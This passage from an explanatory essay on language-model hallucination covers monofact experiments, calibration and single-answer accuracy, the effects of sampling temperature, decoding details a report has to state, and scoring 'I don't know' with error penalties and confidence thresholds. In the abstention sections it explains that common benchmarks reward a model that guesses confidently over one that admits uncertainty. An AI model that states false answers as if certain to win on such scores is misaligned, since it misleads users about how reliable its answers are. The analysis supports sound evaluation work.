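Testing the bound requires knowing both the training data and every true statement, so researchers have mostly used small artificial settings. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

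A well-calibrated model should have hallucinated far more than half the time at the upper end. Miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate, which fits the theory. But Miao and Kearns varied the terms of the inequality to see their effects and did not strictly check the inequality itself, so the experiment supports the direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

They then deliberately made models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned T5-small, an older language model, on invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, though it would have kept improving under ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. This is compatible with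 the theorem, since miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but does not necessarily lower the actual rate.

A newer experiment used larger models and dropped the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, fine-tuned models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a set of elements as a monofact if it appeared in only one training example. When they tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on unseen materials from the same database, a higher monofact rate led to more hallucinations and more correct new answers.

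Their theory explains why the two rise together. If each plausible new candidate has a 10% chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates will make nine false proposals for every true one. At 50%, it will make as many true proposals as false ones. A chemist who can test the proposals may gladly accept either ratio, but wrong dates are useless to someone who asks for a birthday.

Repeating the training data three or five times weakened the pattern. Calibration error then grew with the monofact rate, and extra monofacts no longer produced more correct new answers. The researchers fine-tuned existing models and counted sets of elements instead of individual facts, so this too is an indirect test of the original bound.

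### The reader who gets one answer

These results strengthen the main objection to judging a model by its distribution, which is that a reader receives one answer, and good calibration over many questions does not help that reader if the answer is false.

A weather forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain says so, and listeners can decide whether to take an umbrella. A model that samples its answer is more like a forecaster who announces "rain" on a random three in ten of such days and "dry" on the rest. His announcements have the right frequencies, but they are correct only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), compared with 70% if he always said "dry". Listeners also never hear the 30%, which would have helped them decide about the umbrella.

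Defenders of distribution-level judgement can reply that a distribution is not itself a statement, and that the fault lies with the sampler, which turns probabilities into statements. In Kalai and Vempala's example, a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" helps someone type, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday is probably stating a falsehood. This reply is sound, but it means that a good score for the distribution does not show that the product people use is truthful. An evaluator who wants to know how often users receive false statements has to test the distribution and the sampler together.

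The sampler could instead give the most common answer, or mode. In the register, this raises accuracy from 38% to 50% without making the distribution overconfident, but a user who asks about a person from B or C then always gets a false answer. For the evenly spread birthdays, the mode is no better than a random date. Fan also tested five open models on 300 maths problems, and the most common of 16 answers was wrong on 11% to 40% of the problems. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts the objector's standard, because they defend the distribution by the accuracy of the single answer it produces.

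A model can also abstain or hedge, and only this option helps with an unknown birthday. Kalai and colleagues list several ways to express uncertainty, including leaving out details and asking a question. "In the first half of the year" would be right about half the time, but it is much less informative than a date. Kalai and colleagues also note that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

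Abstaining also loses some correct answers. If a model in the register answered only when it was at least 60% confident, it would never answer, and the 50 people from A would no longer get the correct answer that the mode gave them. Someone has to decide how much a false answer matters compared with a missing one, because the answer distribution doesn't determine that. Abstention also requires the model's confidence to be reliable, so it prevents few of the falsehoods that a model repeats in nearly every sample. Most importantly, anyone who recommends abstaining accepts that a truthful model should not always behave like a sample from its own answer distribution.

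### What a distribution-level score can guarantee

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, as the birthday example shows. A strictly proper score also rewards resolution, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls sharpness.

A high enough Brier score does limit the number of false answers. On each question, the Brier loss (1 minus the Brier score) is at least the square of the probability of a false answer. It follows that

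average rate of false samples ≤ √(1 − average Brier score)

The average Brier score also limits how often the mode can be wrong. If the most common answer is wrong, a false answer is at least as probable as the true one, so the true answer has at most half the probability and the loss is at least 0.5. The mode can therefore be wrong on at most 2 × (1 − average Brier score) of the questions. With an average Brier score of 0.99, at most 10% of samples and 2% of modes can be false. At 0.38, the best possible score in the register for a model that can't tell people apart, the limit for samples is a weak 79%, and the limit for modes exceeds 100%.

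These limits hold only on average, for the questions and sampling conditions in the test. They do not guarantee that any particular answer is true or that a model will admit when it doesn't know. A model could score 0.99 by answering 99.5% of questions perfectly and giving a false answer with complete certainty to the other 0.5%. Its score would be the same whether those questions were about film trivia or drug doses.

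## What does the sampling temperature change?

One of the sampling conditions that affect a model's scores is the temperature, a number that developers, and often users, can set themselves. It enters the calculation just before softmax. If the network gives token *w* the score z(w), sampling at temperature T gives that token the probability

p_T(w) = e^(z(w)/T) ÷ sum of e^(z(v)/T) over all tokens v

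Sampling at temperature T raises each token's ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities don't change. In a toy vocabulary of "all", "the", "your" and "that", a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 into 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 turns them into 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and as T grows, the tokens approach equal probability.

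The frequencies of sampled answers estimate the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) ran a simulated shopping decision 1,000 times at each of several temperatures. At temperature 1, one brand's average share of the sampled choices nearly matched the average probability the model gave it. Above 1.8, the responses became nonsensical.

### The register at four temperatures

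Temperature acts on tokens, so it affects complete answers indirectly. The effect is easiest to see when each answer is a single token, as it could be in the register of 100 people, where the model replies A, B or C. The formula then applies directly to the answer probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the power 1/T is 2, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

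| Temperature | Probabilities of A, B, C | Single-sample accuracy | Collision probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An evaluator who chooses the temperature by accuracy will pick 0, while one who uses the Brier score will pick 1. The same conflict arises for any calibrated model that is uncertain, because lowering the temperature concentrates its distribution, which improves accuracy but worsens the Brier score. In the register, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.66 for people from A, but reduces it from 0.30 to 0.24 for people from B and from 0.20 to 0.11 for people from C.

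An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1. Suppose the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the register is still split 50, 30 and 20. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which is close to the true proportions. The Brier score rises from 0.32 to 0.38, but accuracy falls from 0.43 to 0.38. For an underconfident model, lowering the temperature improves both scores until the probabilities match the true proportions. If its probabilities are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, they match at a temperature of 0.5. Any further reduction raises accuracy but lowers the Brier score.

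In practice, an evaluator has to find the right temperature using questions with known answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted a single temperature this way for instruct models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then sampled ten responses per test question and grouped them by meaning. Across three question sets, the fitted temperature generally gave better semantic confidence than the fixed settings of 0.5 and 1 used in earlier work. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 at temperature 1, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.85 at the fitted temperature.

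Lamb and colleagues also tried learning a different temperature for each token position. This did worse overall, which they attribute partly to overfitting on words that carry little meaning.

A higher temperature does not reliably make errors easier to detect. When Pawar and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.2, the samples all agreed in meaning less often, but error detection did not consistently improve. Some of the added variety was unrelated to whether the model was wrong. Cox and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell when a change in temperature improved AUROC. A system can avoid this conflict by measuring confidence at one temperature and generating the answer that users see at another.

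### Why the most common answer stays on top

When temperature acts directly on answers, it cannot change their order of probability. In the register, A is 1.67 times as likely as B at temperature 1, 2.78 times as likely at temperature 0.5, and 1.29 times as likely at temperature 2. The ratio stays above 1 at every finite temperature because temperature only raises it to a positive power. A vote among enough samples therefore picks A at any of these temperatures.

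If a model gives a misconception a higher probability than the truth, lowering the temperature makes it repeat the error more often. Raising the temperature makes the error less frequent but does not make the true answer the most likely one. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, does not count lowering the temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations. A lower temperature can make repeated runs more alike, but it cannot supply missing knowledge or correct false associations.

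### What changes when temperature acts on tokens

Real answers have several tokens and several possible wordings, so changing the temperature can change which answer is most common. In an earlier example, a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "It's Paris" 0.25, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.10 and "Lyon" 0.35. Each response starts with a different token. Assuming that everything after the first token is certain, 65% of the samples mean Paris at temperature 1. This falls to 57% at 0.5 and 45% at 0.25, where Lyon is the more common answer. Greedy decoding always gives Lyon, because the probability of the correct answer is split among three wordings, each less likely than "Lyon".

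Temperature also adjusts each token's probability without accounting for what follows it. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates this with two-token responses in which each token is *a* or *b*. The model starts with *a* 60% of the time and then continues with another *a* 90% of the time. If it starts with *b*, either continuation is equally likely. The probabilities of the four responses are 0.54 for *aa*, 0.06 for *ab*, and 0.20 each for *ba* and *bb*.

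Squaring these four probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the responses that start with *b* a total probability of 0.21. Sampling each token at temperature 0.5 gives them 0.31. The second total is higher because the first token's adjustment depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and not on how the 0.4 later splits between two less likely responses.

The difference comes from rescaling at every step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the probability of a complete response at temperature T as

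p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

Each Z is the sum of the next-token probabilities at that step, each raised to the power 1/T. In the example, Z at the second token is 0.82 after *a* but 0.50 after *b*, because squaring reduces the sum more when the probabilities are evenly split. Dividing by a smaller Z gives a larger probability, so at low temperatures this rescaling favours responses that pass through uncertain steps. The birthday example had the same problem, since greedy decoding chose "03" as the first token and then chose among twelve almost equally likely months.

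Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses, and they propose a method for sharpening that distribution. Their program regenerates a response from a random point onwards, compares the new version with the old, and keeps one, favouring the more probable. With this method, base models nearly matched models trained by reinforcement learning on a set of maths problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers do not accurately reproduce the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Even a perfect version would sharpen the distribution over strings of text instead of answers grouped by meaning, so Lyon could still become more probable than Paris.

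### Experiments between 0 and 1

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested the common advice to set the temperature to 0 for factual work. Roig gave 35 open models questions about documents included in the prompt. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every correct answer was known. Some questions were about people or details that did not appear in the documents, and a specific answer to one of these counted as a fabrication. Roig used temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs for each configuration and document collections of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

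Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 (53%) of them. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

The fabrication result is weaker than it sounds because it compares temperature 0 with three higher settings combined. If all four temperatures were equally good, one of the higher three would do best about 75% of the time by chance. Temperature 0 did best in 47% of the comparisons on fabrication, almost twice the expected 25%. So 0 is not always the best choice, but the data give little reason to expect that raising the temperature will reduce fabrication for a given model.

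The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, although Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of nearly 9. The best and worst models were more than 70 points apart in accuracy. Some variation had nothing to do with temperature. At temperature 0, Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same type of hardware.

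Roig found a clearer disadvantage of temperature 0 with long documents, where some models repeated themselves and never finished. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran to the length limit in 14.1% of its responses at temperature 0 and in 2.1% at temperature 1. Random sampling can break a loop that greedy decoding would continue because repetition is the most probable continuation.

When models answer from memory, temperature may matter even less. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A response counted as complete if it gave both versions and nothing false. For four open models, switching from temperature 1 to 0 changed the rate of complete responses by at most 0.46 percentage points. The share of responses that contained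 a false answer or no accepted one fell by 1.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B and rose by 0.9 for Gemma-4-31B.

The instructions may partly explain this stability. Pan and colleagues asked the models to list every value they remembered and to say when they knew none. A model that gives two dates similar probabilities can list both in one response, so the result depends less on which date it samples.

Other tests in this range also found small or uncertain effects. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for answers based on a supplied text changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, but the older Falcon-7B fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents and detected an average of 2.5 errors at temperature 0 and 1.8 at temperature 1. The paper describes this trend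 cautiously because the standard deviation exceeded the average at every setting.

Accuracy can stay the same while the answer distribution changes. Suppose equal numbers of people in the register came from A, B and C, while the model still gave these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its accuracy would be one third at every temperature, because gains for people from A would cancel losses for people from B and C. Its Brier score would fall from 0.29 at temperature 1 to 0.17 at 0.5 and −0.33 at 0. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect of temperature, although at temperature 0 the model would always answer A, which is false for two thirds of the people.

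### Steep losses at higher temperatures

Much larger effects appear at temperatures above 1. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. Twelve of the thirteen kept their accuracy up to a temperature of 1.

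At a temperature of 1.3, the share of the six fragile models' responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of responses. It classed all of Llama 3.1 8B's cut-off responses in the sample as incoherent at 1.3, and as coherent reasoning that had run out of space at 0.7.

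A calculation shows how this can happen so suddenly. Suppose a vocabulary includes 50,000 unsuitable tokens that equally share 0.01% of the probability at every step. At temperature 1, a 400-token response has about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. At 1.3, their combined probability rises to about 1% per step, and that chance rises to 98%. At temperature 2, their combined probability is 69% per step, so even a one-word answer will usually fail.

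Longer responses give such tokens more chances to appear. In La Rosa's tests, responses to MMLU-Pro were typically about twice as long as those to the school maths problems in GSM8K. Six models lost a lot of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but only two did on GSM8K. Truncation sampling, which removes the least probable tokens before each draw, recovered most of the loss. With the best truncation method for each fragile model and task, accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 came within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation at 0.7 or 1 did not help models that had kept their accuracy.

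Training after the base stage also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while Hermes-3, which a different developer trained from the same base model, lost 19. La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the Llama models collapsed again when he ran them on different software.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, also found steep losses in accuracy on short factual questions. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2 and sampled each question ten times at each setting, with a limit of five tokens per answer. All five models became less accurate, and the smaller ones in some cases lost over 60% of their accuracy. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B lost less. Fastowski and colleagues present this as evidence against a 2024 paper by Renze and Guven, who found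 that temperature had no significant effect on multiple-choice problems.

But their choice of questions exaggerates the fall. For each model, they kept only questions that it had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy began at 100% and could not rise. Doing the same in the register would keep the 50 people from A. The calibrated model's accuracy on them falls by 50 points, from 1 at temperature 0 to 0.5 at temperature 1. On the whole register, the same change lowers accuracy by only 12 points, from 0.50 to 0.38, because the model now sometimes answers correctly for people from B and C. The selection suits a study of how stable a model's correct answers are, but it cannot show how temperature affects the overall error rate.

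The results therefore conflict largely because the studies address different questions and temperature ranges. Between 0 and 1, most recent models' scores change little on average, and a few change by several points. Above 1, small models can stop producing usable text, especially when they have to reason at length. A claim that temperature does or doesn't affect factual accuracy is useful only if it specifies the model, the task and the temperature range.

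### What a report has to state about decoding

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used in testing and whether users will get the same one. A developer who tests the register model at temperature 0 will report that 50% of its answers are false. If the public product runs at temperature 1, 62% of the answers users receive will be false. Tests for harmful output have the same problem if they use greedy decoding and the product does not.

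Evaluators should state the temperature they used, because "default settings" can mean different values. La Rosa lists defaults of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for the program llama.cpp, and 1 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for its instruct models. Even a single ranking can mix several settings. Pan and colleagues followed the recommendations for each model, so they ran proprietary models at temperature 0, Gemma 4 at 1 and OLMo at 0.6. Their comparison of 0 and 1 suggests that temperature hardly affected their results for four open models, but this may not hold for other benchmarks. If a service ignores the temperature setting, evaluators should report that, along with the model version and the date of the test.

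The report also needs to name any truncation method and its setting. Top-p, a common method, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. With top-p, a model does not sample from its full distribution even at temperature 1. The order of the two steps also matters, because applying temperature before truncation can leave a different set of tokens than applying it afterwards. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by up to 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

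Length limits and the treatment of unfinished responses can matter more than either. Even at temperature 0.7, OLMo-3 reached La Rosa's limit of 1,024 tokens on 47% of its MMLU-Pro responses. On GSM8K, the grading program took the last number in a response if it found no properly stated answer, so incoherent text could count as a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, similar text usually counted as having no answer. Measuring how often a model states falsehoods therefore requires separate figures for false answers and unusable responses.

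The report should also name the software that runs the model. Roig measured a fabrication rate of 14.4% for DeepSeek V3.1 on one type of hardware and 6.4% on another, both at temperature 0, and suspects that different versions of the same serving software caused the gap. That gap is much larger than the typical effect of temperature in the study.

Evaluators should also report how many responses they used per question, whether the score is an average or a vote, and whether they chose the temperature after seeing the results. Roig's lowest fabrication rate, 1.19% for GLM 4.5, is the best result across all temperatures and hardware, so a user with one fixed setting should expect a somewhat higher rate. Publishing the individual responses, as La Rosa did, lets readers calculate the collision probability and the Brier score for each setting.

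## How should "I don't know" be scored?

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a false answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

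Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a test-taker might have about the correct answer. They also imagine two models with the same knowledge. Model A answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure and never states a falsehood. Model B guesses when it is unsure, and it scores higher on most benchmarks.

In OpenAI's post about the research, Kalai and colleagues give a real example from SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions:

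| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24% | 22% |
| Errors | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24%.

The same difference appears between open models in *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how much models know about people, places and things. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of them correctly, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Models can also abstain too much, as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when they each declined about half of the questions, which limits their usefulness.

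### The confidence threshold

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore has a positive expected score exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty sets *t* as the confidence threshold above which a model should answer rather than abstain.

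| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both score below a model that declines every question, which earns 0. Any penalty above about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%, ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini above o4-mini. These calculations apply the penalty after the fact, and the models might abstain more often if their instructions mentioned it.

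The threshold rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that a pattern-recognition system does best by rejecting cases in which its probability of being right is too low. Exams have used the same idea, either deducting points for errors (negative marking) or giving partial credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. For example, a penalty of a quarter of a point per error sets the threshold at 0.2, so on a question with five options a blind guess earns nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option should guess.

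### Averaging over thresholds gives a proper score

As the threshold approaches 1, the penalty for an error grows without limit. Multiplying all the points by 1 − t avoids this without changing the best decision. A correct answer then earns 1 − t, an error −t, and an abstention 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, in which the expected score for answering is p − t.

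Suppose a model has confidence *c* in its answer, gives the answer at every threshold below *c*, and abstains at the rest. If an evaluator averages its score evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the result is

c − ½c² if the answer is correct, and −½c² if it is wrong

Doubling this gives 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the Brier score computed from only one answer's probability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same quadratic score in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and point out that it is strictly proper.

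For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right but the model's confidence is 90%, the model answers when it should abstain at every threshold t between 0.7 and 0.9. Each of these mistakes lowers its expected score by t − 0.7. The loss averages 0.1 over a fifth of all thresholds, so the overall score drops by 0.02. Confidence of 50% lowers the score by the same amount, because the model then abstains at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where answering would have scored higher on average. In general, if the model has confidence c in an answer whose probability of being right is p, the loss is ½(c − p)², which is zero only when c equals p.

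Giving some thresholds more weight than others produces other proper scores. Wu and colleagues show that weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasize thresholds near 0 and 1, lead to a logarithmic score, which they keep finite by leaving out the most extreme thresholds. Moon credits Schervish (1989) and Ehm and colleagues (2016) with the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores.

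A single fixed threshold is a much weaker test, because it only checks whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of that threshold. If *t* is 0.75 and a model's answers are right 80% of the time, the model scores the same with 76% confidence as with 99%. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so evaluators must vary the threshold to detect this kind of overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it responds correctly at every threshold. Evaluators can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability or finding every wording of an answer.

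Even the average over all thresholds measures less than the full Brier score. In the register of 100 people, a model that can't tell them apart does best to answer A at thresholds below 0.5 and abstain above that. Its doubled average score is 0.5² = 0.25, while the matching distribution has a Brier score of 0.38. The remaining 0.13 is 0.3² + 0.2², the credit for correctly dividing the rest of the probability between B and C. Threshold scores don't measure that division because they depend only on the answer the model gives.

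### When abstention is itself sampled

A model that samples its output can also vary in whether it answers at all. It may say "I don't know" in 40% of its responses to a question and give a specific answer in the other 60%. The overall abstention rate doesn't measure whether the model declines the right questions.

Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. When either of two models answers, it is right 90% of the time on the easy questions and 20% of the time on the hard ones. The first model declines each question 40% of the time. The second always declines the hard questions and always answers the easy ones.

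| Expected result per 100 questions | Declines 40% of the time on every question | Always declines the hardest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 40 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 37.2 | 54 |
| Errors | 22.8 | 6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 14.4 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −31.2 | 36 |

The two models abstain equally often, but the first makes almost four times as many errors. Asking each question twice would also distinguish them. The first model makes the same choice (to answer or to decline) both times on only 52% of the questions, while the second always does.

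A model cannot improve its expected threshold score by randomising whether it answers. If it answers with probability *r*, independently of whether its answer would be right, its expected score is r × (p − t). This is linear in *r*, so no value of *r* scores higher than the better of never answering and always answering. The model should always answer if *p* is above *t* and always abstain if *p* is below it. If the two are equal, the choice makes no difference. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, always answering an easy question scores an expected 0.4 on the rescaled score, and answering it 60% of the time scores 0.24. On a hard question, answering 60% of the time scores an expected −0.18, and abstaining scores 0.

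The same reasoning applies to the choice between answers. In the register, a model that always answers A has an expected score of 0.5 − t, while one that samples from the matching distribution has 0.38 − t. At a threshold of 0.45, the first model should answer and the second should abstain, even though both have the same information. Threshold scores therefore reward a model for giving its most probable answer and for accurately estimating how reliable that answer is. Like single-sample accuracy, they don't reward sampling answers in the right proportions.

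Some variation in abstention is useful, however. A reasoning model may find a way to check its answer in six attempts out of ten, answer in those six and decline in the other four. Its choice varies because it depends on what the model worked out in each attempt, not on chance. An evaluator can test for this by requiring the model to always answer. If its forced answers are less accurate than its voluntary answers to the same questions, its abstentions were selective.

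### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to every question. They would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and list the points for correct answers, errors and "I don't know". For ordinary accuracy, where *t* is 0, the instructions could ask for a best guess instead. The researchers would also change established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because if they only added a few separate tests for hallucination, the other benchmarks would still reward guessing.

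The case for stating the penalty is that a hidden one leaves no single best way to respond. Heavier penalties would favor models that abstain more often, and developers would disagree about which penalty is fair. If the instructions state the threshold, one model could be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading would then be objective even if the thresholds were arbitrary or random.

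One objection is that chatbot users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. The same question about a drug's maximum dose could come from someone writing a quiz or someone treating a child. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A company that knows its users could set a threshold in the hidden instructions for its product. *TIAR* (2026) instead describes a training method that needs no stated risk level and adapts to the difficulty of each question. But two equally hard questions can call for very different thresholds if their stakes differ.

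Like the Brier score, a single penalty also gives no credit for near misses, and it is unclear how to score a vague but true reply such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", though they prefer it to scoring answers only as right or wrong, which gives no credit for admitting uncertainty.

These objections apply more to everyday use than to testing, since a benchmark can state any threshold. A more serious problem for benchmarks is that models may not follow the rule they are given. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error, which sets the same threshold as a penalty does. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by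 always abstaining.

Abstention depended far more on how the prompt offered it than on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have increased abstention. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. One model did this on as many as 40% of the questions.

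The models' poor knowledge of their own confidence doesn't fully explain these failures. In a separate test, Moon showed the models a possible answer, told them the probability it was correct, stated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites 2026 work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose. They still departed from the rule, and GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Training on stated thresholds isn't a reliable fix either. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a random threshold for each question and rewarded it based on that threshold, its refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. It also declined too many questions at a threshold of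 0, where it should always have answered.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability it gave to "yes" into a realistic chance of being right. The program released the answer only if this chance exceeded *t*, so raising the threshold could never produce more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method scored clearly better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions of PopQA, it scored worse than letting the models decide at a threshold of 0.75.

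### What current benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower (3 or 4, for being unhelpful) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

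AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of errors, and abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. An error therefore lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't give the penalty, so it leaves unclear whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure.

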